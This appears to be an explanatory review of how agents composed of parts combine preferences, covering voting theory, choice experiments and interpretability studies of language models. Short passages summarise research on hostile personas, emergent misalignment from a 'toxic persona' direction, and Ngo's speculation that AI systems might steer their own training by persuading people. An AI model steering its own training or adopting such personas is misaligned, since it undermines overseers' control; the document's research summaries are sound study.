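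With a third outcome, all the subagents can gain. In the table, the ambition and boredom subagents both expect rest but disagree about what else might happen.

| Distribution | Rest | Work | Football | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition's own | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.386 for ambition |
| Boredom's own | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.386 for boredom |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | −0.381 for each |
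| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.403 for each |

The geometric mean moves some probability from work and football, where the subagents disagree, to rest, where they agree. The plain average leaves rest at 0.90 and lowers both scores. Lee and colleagues prove that under plain averaging, no subagent can gain without another losing.

Some subagents can't form a group that benefits them all, whatever their weights. Suppose fatigue, ambition and boredom each favour a different activity, giving it a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. Each subagent gains only if the group gives its favourite a probability above 98%, and at most one activity can have a probability that high.

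Lee and colleagues prove that when a group's combined distribution benefits all its members, every distribution close enough to it also splits into subagents that all gain. But if a subagent itself has parts, those parts may lose even when the subagent gains. One can also split any distribution without zero probabilities into any number of different subagents, so a successful split isn't evidence that a network contains those parts.

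### Is a high log score what a part wants?

Lee and colleagues chose the log score because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of text. But training changes a model's predictions to fit fixed text, whereas the paper's definition of welfare keeps a subagent's predictions fixed and counts it as better off when outcomes change to fit them. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance would get a higher expected score if it always rained, but this doesn't mean the forecaster wants rain. The definition makes more sense under active inference, a theory in which agents try to bring about what they predict, though whether parts of a trained network do this is a separate question.

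The definition also measures gains from an odd starting point, in which each subagent draws an outcome at random from its own distribution. If the person always rested, ambition and boredom would each score −0.105, much better than the −0.381 they get from the geometric mean. A subagent that wanted a high log score would therefore choose rest every time. The two subagents that gave rest 0.6 and 0.9 would also both gain if the agent always rested. The method of combination rules out a joint gain for them, even though they both prefer rest to work.

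### Bringing out a persona in order to suppress it

Users of language models have noticed that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile answers from it. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues represent helpfulness and hostility as personas, which are subagents with opposed preferences. If a developer gives the helpful persona more weight but lets the overall distribution change very little, then either an opposed persona must gain weight to offset the change or personas similar to the helpful one must lose it. This result follows almost directly from the limit on how much the distribution can change, so it matters less when developers allow larger changes.

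The paper also proves that, within such a limit, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of harmful outputs more than only strengthening the helpful one. Each persona gives the developer a direction in which to change the distribution. For small changes, if the existing directions allow a reduction of three percentage points and a new one at right angles to them allows four on its own, the Pythagorean theorem gives a combined reduction of about five.

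The advantage depends on the hostile persona providing a direction that the developer didn't already have. Any other new direction related to the harmful outputs would also help, even if it didn't correspond to a persona. The calculation doesn't include the downsides of bringing the persona out, or the risk that later training fails to remove it. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found these personas in a particular model. Finding them would require tests on trained networks.

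### Parts that exaggerate

Weighted sums work as intended only if the weights apply to what the parts really want. In the free-afternoon example with equal weights, the person rests, which ambition likes least. If ambition exaggerates how much it likes football, the person plays football instead. The other parts can exaggerate in response.

| Latest change | Rest | Work | Football | The person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
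| All parts are honest | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | rests |
| Ambition raises football from 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | plays |
| Fatigue raises work from 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | works |
| Boredom raises rest from 0.6 to 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.9 | 1.7 | rests |

Each time a part exaggerates, the chosen activity changes from that part's least favourite to its second favourite. Ambition can now raise its number for football again, and the parts can continue until each rates its second choice almost as high as its first. All three totals are then close to 2. The reported numbers no longer reflect how strongly each part wants each activity, which is what broke the cycle, so the choice cycles again.

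In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem that shows how general the problem is. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win. Unless one voter always gets their favourite among those options, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of reports, such as strengths of desire.

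An agent can avoid the problem in special cases. If it picks a part at random and follows that part's report, no part gains by lying, but the agent's choices become hard to predict. Lying also doesn't help if the options lie along a line and the median part decides. When the person divided four extra hours between work and football, the median was two hours of work and ambition wanted four. Ambition couldn't raise the median by reporting a different number, and reporting less than two could only lower it.

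Critch notes that a party might also exaggerate what it could get without a deal, or misstate its beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to that party. A part like hunger probably can't plan such deception. But if an agent learns to attend to whichever part sends the strongest signal, and the parts adjust their signals to get attention, exaggeration could develop without planning.

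### A coalition instead of a sum

Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors, proposes a looser kind of union in the essay *Coalitional agency*. Ngo had argued earlier that AI systems might simplify their goals as they become more intelligent, ending up with a single goal that people find worthless, such as making endless copies of a small squiggle. The essay considers how an AI's existing goals could prevent this. It treats them as subagents that understand their situation, try to preserve themselves, and bargain with a higher-level goal of making the agent's goals more systematic. Outside rewards and penalties don't control the agent, but they affect each goal's bargaining position.

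In this picture, goals can change without disappearing. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get to heaven, but who then learns that it doesn't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Goals that gain influence early can keep it even after other subagents become much more intelligent. The agent's later goals therefore depend heavily on its history and are hard to predict from its present abilities.

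Ngo sees problems with each assumption. The assumption that subagents understand their situation is speculative, and less plausible for simpler subagents. Training may also change an AI's goals without giving the subagents a chance to bargain, though Ngo suggests that future systems may influence their own training, for example by producing the data or by persuading people to change the process. The subagents also need some reason to keep their agreements. An agent may keep its past self's promises because it wants its future self to keep the ones it makes now, but Ngo leaves open whether this reason is strong enough.

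The question of promises becomes pressing if the coalition doesn't maximise a weighted sum. Ngo draws on Scott Garrabrant's argument that bargaining need not satisfy the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, if one lottery is better than another, mixing both with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, can violate it. Suppose fatigue and ambition each want the evening, and only one can have it. The one that gets it gains 1 and the other gains 0, so the product is 0. A coin toss gives each an expected gain of 0.5, which raises the product to 0.25.

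The coalition therefore prefers the toss to either result, which is impossible for an agent that maximises a weighted sum. But if fatigue wins the toss, the same rule favours tossing again. Unless the parts stick to the result, they could keep tossing forever, and an outsider could charge them for every toss.

One reader of the essay objected that it doesn't define a goal, and that its only argument for coalitions is that they avoid some problems of other models. The criticism is fair, because without a rule for bargaining the proposal makes few testable predictions. Ngo also calls it speculative and vague. A more sympathetic reader compared such agents to the Persian and Roman empires, which often respected the customs of peoples who surrendered. The comparison suggests that a subagent's protection may depend on its bargaining power. Ngo hopes this could work in people's favour, since a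 subagent that shares human values might gain influence just because it could warn people about the others.

Ngo also worries that if every subagent has a say in every decision, the agent will become as dysfunctional as some old organisations. Giving each subagent its own area of responsibility might help. But then, like the committees that planned the person's week, the subagents could be stuck with one plan even though they would all prefer another that changed several areas at once.

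## Can choices reveal the parts behind them?

Someone who builds an agent from parts knows the rule that combines them. For a person, an animal or a trained network, nobody wrote down such a rule, so an observer has to infer any such rule from behaviour. In the free afternoon example, a vote among fatigue, ambition and boredom produced a cycle. An observer who sees only the cycle may want to know whether three such subagents produced it.

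### A committee for every pattern

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proves that majority voting among consistent voters can produce any pattern of choices between pairs. Suppose an observer records a person's choice between each pair of four activities (rest, work, football and reading), which makes six choices. If the person chose rest over work, the observer can write down two imaginary subagents.

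| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subagent | rest | work | football | reading |
| Its partner | reading | football | rest | work |

Both subagents rank rest above work, but they disagree about each of the other five pairs, so their votes on those pairs cancel. The observer adds two subagents in the same way for each of the other choices. The resulting committee of twelve makes all six of the person's choices, each by seven votes to five. With n options the method needs n(n − 1) subagents, and it works whether the person's choices form a consistent ranking or contain cycles.

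Choices between pairs of options therefore can't refute the claim that a majority of subagents made them, or identify the subagents. McGarvey's method gives six voters for the free afternoon, although three are enough. For larger sets of options, Shelah's *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* credits Paul Erdős and Leo Moser with a construction in which the number of voters grows only in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of options.

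Shelah also shows that the voters don't need consistent rankings. Each voter's choices can come from a single pattern of choices between pairs, however many cycles it contains, by renaming its options. With the right mix of such voters, majority vote can produce any possible pattern, as long as at least one option in the original pattern beats more or fewer than half of its rivals. This always holds with four options, because nothing can beat exactly half of three rivals. So subagents that each have cycles in their choices can form an agent whose choices fit a consistent ranking.

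Dropping the assumption of majority rule does not help the observer. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extends McGarvey's theorem to many other rules that treat all options alike and never count extra support against an option, provided only that each voter has little power.

### What a head count buys

An observer who knows the number of subagents can rule out only a little. According to *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026), three voters can produce every pattern of majority choices among seven or fewer options. There are 6,880 patterns for eight options, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one, and three voters can't produce 96 of them. An observer would therefore have to see all 28 pairwise choices among eight options, and find one of those 96 patterns, to learn that the agent isn't a majority of three.

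Five voters can produce every pattern of pairwise majority preferences among twelve options. The smallest pattern they can't produce has between 13 and 22 options. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) presented an explicit example with 43 options. The smallest previous explicit example had about 600 million.

Such conclusions are also fragile. Five voters can't produce one pattern on 23 options, in which every option beats exactly eleven others. Reversing any one of its 253 results gives a pattern they can produce, so a single mistake by the agent or the observer could hide the evidence. The proof took Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's search program 22 hours on a laptop, after a general-purpose solver had failed to settle the question in six weeks.

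Knowing what the subagents are like helps more than knowing how many there are. If an odd number of them vote by distance along a line, a single cycle in the agent's choices refutes the model. In Feld and Grofman's model of voting in one's head, the subagents vote by distance in a plane. A single choice of an option far outside the yolk over one near its centre would refute that model.

### A different ranking for every menu

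So far the observer has seen only choices between pairs. Larger menus give more information, but also allow more explanations of the agent's choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider an agent that has several rankings and follows one of them, depending on the menu. Their first example is a diner who chooses chicken when the only other option is steak, but chooses steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

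This kind of explanation can fit any pattern of choices, because N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. Let b be the agent's choice from the full menu. For each other option, write a ranking with that option first and b second. When the agent chooses something other than b, the ranking that puts that option first explains the choice. When the agent chooses b from a smaller menu, the ranking that puts a missing option first explains it. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings.

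They therefore judge an explanation by the smallest number of rankings that can account for the choices. Two rankings for a hundred dishes would be informative, but 99 would not. Even this measure can mislead an observer about the parts behind the choices. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine has a simple rule and one ranking, by price, but with 16 wines an observer would need four rankings to explain the orders.

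Suppose a voter always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale. With 100 possible candidates, the number of rankings needed to explain the voter's choices is between 41 and 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter may be better described as balancing two opposed considerations. An observer who assumed that subagents take turns would then infer at least 41 subagents when there were only two, pulling in opposite directions.

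*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that knowing the aggregation rule, which combines the selves' preferences, is typically not enough to test a multi-self theory. The researcher must also limit the number of selves, because the range of behaviour that a rule can explain grows in proportion to that number. The paper measures how irregular the behaviour is by counting violations of independence, as when the diner switched from chicken to steak. Choices can therefore refute a claim that three selves follow a known rule, but not a theory that lets the researcher add a self after each unexpected choice.

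### Seventeen students in a circle

An experimenter can still predict a particular cycle and look for it, despite the theorems. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
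| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

X is better than Y on two of the three attributes, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. A student who always chose the option that was better on more attributes would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Seventeen students chose in this cycle, and none chose in the opposite one. May took such results as evidence that, in many economic situations, no utility function can represent people's preferences even approximately.

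All seventeen cycles went the same way, but this is less striking because only five students chose Z over Y, which the opposite cycle requires. Each student compared each pair only once, so some of the cycles may have been slips. But to explain them all, slips would have to be common, with at least 17 of the 62 students making one.

The totals also show that some of the students were inconsistent on this occasion. A student with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so 62 consistent students could have made at most 124 choices that agreed with it. In fact 39 chose X over Y, 57 chose Y over Z and 33 chose Z over X, which adds up to 129. Totals can hide most of the cycles in a group, though. Here seventeen students chose in the cycle, but the total exceeded the limit by only five because many of the others agreed with just one step.

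### Tversky's gamblers

Giving one person the same choices repeatedly provides better evidence. The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1969, with five gambles. They ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step.

Tversky expected people to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning, unless the chances were too close to matter, in which case they would choose the bigger prize. This rule produces cycles, as did the hierarchy in which ambition determined the choice when differences in fatigue were small. A person following it takes the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the two extremes.

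*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's procedure. Eighteen students first chose between neighbouring gambles and between the two extremes, three times each. Eight of them mostly showed the expected pattern and came back for the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions they chose between all ten pairs, twenty times each, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, and found significant cycles in five of the eight students.

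### Cycles or changes of mind?

People often choose differently when they face the same pair again. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that Tversky's method wrongly counts such variation as inconsistency. In its example, a thesis adviser always chooses the meeting place nearest to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days a week. On any one day she ranks the three meeting places consistently, by distance, but over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

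The adviser behaves like the person whose subagents drew lots for each free afternoon. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. Write P(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B. Whatever the mixture, every three options must satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

This is the same limit that applied to May's students, with one person's changing states in place of the students: the three proportions can add up to at most 2. The adviser's total is exactly 2, which passes. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time would have a total of 2.1 and fail, even though the majority choices in each pair form a consistent ranking. With up to five options, if a person's choices satisfy the condition for every three options, in both directions around the cycle,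 some mixture of rankings fits them.

Repeated choices can therefore distinguish some internal structures that single choices can't. If fatigue, ambition and boredom have fixed rankings and decide by majority vote, the sum is 3. If they draw lots to decide which of them makes each choice, the sum is 2. If the majority voting system makes errors in a fraction e of its choices, the sum is 3(1 − e), which exceeds the limit of 2 when e is less than one third.

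Indifference can also look like a cyclic preference, because Tversky's students had to pick one gamble from each pair. Suppose someone doesn't care which of three gambles they get and in effect tosses a coin each time. If each pair comes up an odd number of times, the majority choices can form eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles. An observer who only counts majorities would therefore find a cycle in about a quarter of such people.

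Researchers have since reached quite different conclusions from the same eight students' choices. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's statistics. Ranyard and colleagues ran newer versions of the tests and calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

| Analysis of Tversky's eight students | No single majority ranking fits | No mixture of rankings fits |
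|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 | not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | not tested | at most 2 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, significance tests | 3 | 2 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, Bayes factors | 6 | 3 |

The counts differ partly because a significance test rejects the consistent model only when the evidence against it is strong, whereas a Bayes factor measures which model the evidence favours. Three students probably had cycles that no mixture of rankings can explain. They came from a group of 18 that Tversky had screened for people likely to show such cycles, so their results are weak evidence of how common the cycles are.

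Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 datasets, including May's, that each combined choices from many participants. Twelve exceeded the limits for a mixture, but only four did so significantly, which is no more than chance would explain. This is good evidence that consistent people could have produced the reported cycles. It does little to show that the people were consistent, because a group would pass even if half its members chose in a cycle and the other half agreed with only one of its steps, making the sum exactly 2.

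Attempts to replicate Tversky's finding have had mixed results. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, returned to his question because the original analysis hadn't allowed each person to have a different true ranking. *Risky decision making* lists their study among several that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and colleagues list others that did find majority cycles. In the four replications they examined, earlier Bayesian analyses had found strong evidence against any mixture of rankings for about a quarter of the participants. On present evidence, the choices most people make between gambles, but not all people, fit consistent but changing preferences.

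For that minority, the frequencies of their choices also give evidence about the process behind them. Tversky had a second explanation, in which people weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes every time, instead of ignoring differences below a threshold. Ranyard and colleagues built a model of each explanation and found that both allow exactly the same cycles, so the direction of people's choices alone can't distinguish them. The models differ in how reliably a person makes each choice. With a threshold, reliability jumps when the difference in chances becomes large enough to matter, and with weighing it changes gradually. Six of Tversky's students had choices that the weighing model could explain as cycles, and for five of them it fitted significantly better than the threshold model. So the students probably weren't following a strict hierarchy.

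### Can a cycle be reasonable?

Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) point out in *The voting paradox … with a single voter* that Condorcet's paradox can arise when one person compares risky options. They conclude that the resulting cycles can be justified, although economists usually treat a proven cycle as a defect.

Three scratch cards illustrate the paradox. Each has three equally likely prizes.

| Card | Prizes | Average |
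|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | $5 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | $5 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 | $5 |

Any two of the cards give nine equally likely pairs of prizes. A pays more than B in five of the nine, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always takes the card that will probably pay more therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The cycle arises as it can in majority voting, with the pairs of prizes in place of voters. It requires no conflict within the person, so an observer who took it as a sign of competing drives would be wrong.

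Whether the cycle is reasonable depends on what the person wants. In a contest where the higher prize wins, it makes sense to pick the card that probably beats the opponent's. But in that contest "A against B" and "A against C" are different options, so the cycle disappears once the options are fully described. The cycle is much harder to defend for someone who only wants money, because a seller could charge them repeatedly to trade around it (a "money pump").

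The evidence that people choose this way is also disputed. Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported predictable cycles in 2018, and two years later Butler and Michael Birnbaum argued over whether errors could explain them.

### Agents whose parts we can watch

Some composite agents have parts that researchers can observe separately. When a colony of *Temnothorax* ants loses its nest, scouts look for another small cavity, and the whole colony moves in. The ants prefer dark nests with small entrances. In 2009, the biologists Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt reported an experiment in which they offered colonies two nests, one darker and the other with a smaller entrance, and then added a decoy that was clearly worse than only one of them. People often shift towards the option that clearly beats a decoy, but the colonies did not.

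In 2011 Takao Sasaki and Pratt gave such choices both to whole colonies and to single ants. The decoy changed the preferences of single ants but not those of colonies. An observer who saw only where colonies moved would infer a steady goal and have no reason to suspect that the ants' preferences were so easy to shift. Shelah's theorem shows that a consistent whole with inconsistent parts is mathematically possible, and these ant colonies come close to being a real example.

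Edwards and Pratt suggest that the colony avoids the bias caused by the decoy because most of its ants see only one nest and so can't compare nests. A scout that finds a site inspects it and then leads other ants there, starting sooner if the site is good. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, they begin carrying the rest of the colony to it. The colony's choice therefore depends on how quickly ants gather at each site. Pooling many judgments wouldn't remove the bias by itself, because it cancels out only random mistakes, and a decoy pushes every ant that compares the nests in the same direction.

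Unlike majority voting between pairs, this process in effect gives each nest a score that doesn't depend on the other nests, so the resulting preferences can't form a cycle. If this explanation is right, a decoy would sway a colony in which every scout had visited every nest. The explanation doesn't imply that colonies always choose better than single ants. Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues found in 2013 that colonies were better than single ants at telling nests apart when the difference was small, but not when it was large.

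The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell without a brain. Its regions pulse at rates that depend on local conditions, and each influences its neighbours. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported an experiment in which slime moulds chose between foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. Their choices between pairs contained no cycles and fitted a ranking, unlike those of some students in May's and Tversky's experiments. But adding a third, inferior food made them choose one of the original foods more often, so their preferences still depended on which other foods were available. This may be because a slime mould's regions, unlike ants at separate nests, are always in contact, so the response to one food can affect the response to another.

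## Do single neural networks contain competing parts?

A neural network is easier to examine than an ant colony or a slime mould. Researchers can read every number inside it, change some of them and run the same choice again, so they can test claims about its parts that they could never settle by observing its choices alone.

To show that a network is a composite agent, researchers would have to locate parts of it that push its choices in different directions. They would also have to show that removing or strengthening a part changes the network's revealed goal as some aggregation rule predicts. A change in behaviour alone would not show that the part had a preference, because damage to almost any piece of a network changes its behaviour somehow.

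The free afternoon illustrates such predictions. Suppose researchers could raise or lower ambition without changing fatigue or boredom. The table uses the strengths of desire from the example in which the person added them up and rested.

| Strength of ambition | If the person adds strengths | If the parts vote by majority |
|---|---|---|
| removed | rests | rest beats work, other pairs tie |
| normal | rests | cycle |
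| 1.3 times normal | plays football | cycle |
| twice normal | works | cycle |

If a network's parts vote, a part with one vote still has one vote when its signal doubles. Gradually changing the strength of a part's signal can therefore show whether the network adds signals or counts votes, even when both rules lead to the same choice at normal strength.

### A maze with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

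The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes divide. Always predicting the cheese route would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which affected the choice even after controlling for the length of the walk.

About halfway through the network, its activity is made up of 128 grids of numbers, 11 of which track where the cheese is. When the team replaced the values in those 11 grids with values from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. With values from a maze that had the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the network to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the network more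 effectively, which suggests that other circuits also track the cheese.

The team also recorded how the network's activity differs with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the network to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. When the researchers subtracted the cheese difference and added the corner difference at the same time, both effects appeared and neither interfered with the other.

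That independence is fairly good evidence of two separable influences. The one-sidedness is harder to explain with a weighted sum, in which strengthening a part should have the opposite effect of weakening it. One possible explanation is that subtracting the cheese edit removed information about where the cheese was but left the tendency to pursue it intact, since the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

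Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, had already proposed a theory of such influences with Quintin Pope. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In this theory, human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. If a friend's smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to it have more influence the next time the friend is around. A network that goes for cheese mainly when cheese is near fits this description well.

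The theory is much vaguer about how shards combine. Pope and Turner compare the process to bidding, but bids could add up or the highest single bid could win. If one shard bids 3 for the corner and two others bid 2 each for the cheese, the cheese wins if bids add up, and the corner wins if only the highest bid counts. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* argues that nobody can attach numbers to the theory's concepts, which makes its explanations hard to prove wrong.

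### Facts against falsehoods

A simpler conflict occurs in language models when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks the model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model can recall "Paris" or copy "Rome". Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced both recall and copying through the network and found places where they could control which was stronger.

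Their interventions worked on attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which re-examines the work, describes the results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Weakening a head that supported the fact made true answers much rarer. Strengthening such heads at specific positions raised the share of true answers to about half. If each head had one equal vote, strengthening a head that already supported the fact would change nothing, so this result favours weighted influence.

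The parts are harder to separate in other cases. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski and Thakur, 2025) reproduced the main findings but found much less specialisation among the heads of a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. It also found that the falsehood had much less influence when the prompt didn't repeat it word for word. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, 2026) studied models that had learned two inconsistent facts about the same subject in training. The conflicts often arose and ended in the final layers. Heads devoted to one of the competing facts were far more common when the researcher had planted the conflict than when it came from real data, and interventions on real conflicts worked much less well. The clearest evidence of distinct parts may therefore come from conflicts that are unusually easy to separate into parts.

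Competing parts can also share circuits. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) followed a small network as it learned to answer in two ways, by using examples in the prompt and by relying more on what it had memorised. The two strategies competed for one layer of the network but shared circuits in the next, and the first strategy depended on the second to develop. Removing a shared circuit would damage both strategies, so the removal test can fail even when the parts compete.

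All these mechanisms favour one next word over another, which is a preference only in a weak sense. An attention head that makes "Paris" more likely as the next word need not rank outcomes in the world.

### Why a transformer adds

Most language models are transformers, whose design makes addition the natural way to combine signals. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back. After the last layer, the network rescales the list and converts it into a score for every possible next word, and words with higher scores get higher probabilities.

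The last conversion is linear once the scale is fixed, so researchers can divide the difference between two words' scores into contributions from separate components. Suppose one component raises "rest" over "work" by 3 points, and two others each raise "work" over "rest" by 1. Most of the components favour work, but the network adds the contributions, gets +1 for rest, and picks rest over work with a probability of 73%. Logarithmic pooling adds its subagents' log probabilities in the same way.

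Addition is only part of the computation, though. Later layers take the output of earlier ones as input, so one component can cancel another or act only when another is inactive, much like a veto. A layer could also take a majority vote by converting each signal to +1 or −1 before adding them.

A network that adds up its components' signals can still have cyclic preferences. In a single run, each word gets one score, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. But "rest or work?" and "rest or football?" are separate runs. A component whose output depends on both options may add 3 points to the score for rest when the alternative is work, but only 1 when it is football. The model's answers to three such questions can therefore form a cycle, with rest chosen over work, work over football, and football over rest.

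The closest thing to evidence that values combine by weight comes from *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026). Che and Wu gave five models requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. Another language model scored how well each response preserved each value. Che and Wu then looked for a direction in the network's activity along which each value has a fixed number, called its loading. They predicted which value would win a conflict from the difference between the two values' loadings, multiplied by the network's current position along that direction.

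If this works, one can predict a conflict between honesty and privacy from other conflicts that involve one or the other. Che and Wu left out the pair they wanted to predict and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five models averaged between 0.69 and 0.81. In one model, they also pushed the activity along the predicted directions. The balance between the two values moved the intended way for all eight pairs tested, by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Pushing along random directions moved it by 3.2 points.

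For any one state of the network, this method gives each value a single score, so the ranking of values can't contain a cycle. But Che and Wu built this property into their method and didn't compare the method with a voting model. Their predictions were weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and wellbeing, and with fewer source pairs they put honesty and privacy in the wrong order. The shared direction seems mainly to contrast helpfulness and respect for the user's autonomy with the protective values, which looks more like a single scale than ten subagents.

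### The missing test

No study appears to have tested a majority-rule or agenda-control prediction inside a single network. Chawla and colleagues come closest by describing a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", but they studied only the models' answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews networks that learn voting rules from data. These networks receive the votes as input, so the work shows that networks can compute voting rules but doesn't show that their own parts vote.

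Researchers could run this test with existing methods. They would need three components that rank three options in the same pattern as fatigue, ambition and boredom, and that keep those rankings on new questions. If the components decide by majority rule, the network's preferences should form a cycle, even when one component's signal is made 50% stronger, and the option the questioner introduces last should win. If the network instead adds up fixed scores, the same option should win in every order. Researchers would also have to present each pair in both orders to rule out effects of wording.

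### Personas as directions

The parts of language models that have attracted the most attention are personas, patterns of activity that go with a kind of character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how researchers extract one. They average the network's activity over responses that show a trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't. They can add the resulting direction to the residual stream to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken it, or combine several directions.

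Personas help explain why training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced this to a few directions in the model's internal activations, chiefly one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening that direction made harmful behaviour more common, and weakening it made such behaviour rarer. A little further training on harmless data could reverse the problem, even if the data had nothing to do with good behaviour.

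Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four other models. Harmful training strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Changing a single feature could make well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, or return badly behaved ones almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

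Personas can therefore be located in the network and strongly affect behaviour, but it is less clear that they compete. If the villain grows stronger as the assistant grows weaker, the network may contain two opposed parts or a single variable with the two personas at its ends. Researchers could tell these apart by changing one direction while holding the other fixed, as the maze study did with cheese and corner. A persona would also have to rank outcomes consistently to count as a voter, and a rate of harmful answers doesn't show that it does.

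### Do the choices fit one ranking?

If a network had strongly opposed parts that voted, its choices should contain cycles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them in 23 language models. The models chose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models produced fewer cycles, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

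Coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but majority votes among three voters with unrelated random rankings would produce them in only about 5.6%, so a low rate is weaker evidence of coherence than it may seem. The largest models had even lower rates. Their results are evidence against equal voters with unrelated rankings, but voters who mostly agree would also produce few cycles, and so would any number of parts if the network adds up the strengths of their preferences.

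Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to read an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. This is evidence that something like a total score exists inside the network, but it doesn't show whether the total comes from one source or from many conflicting ones.

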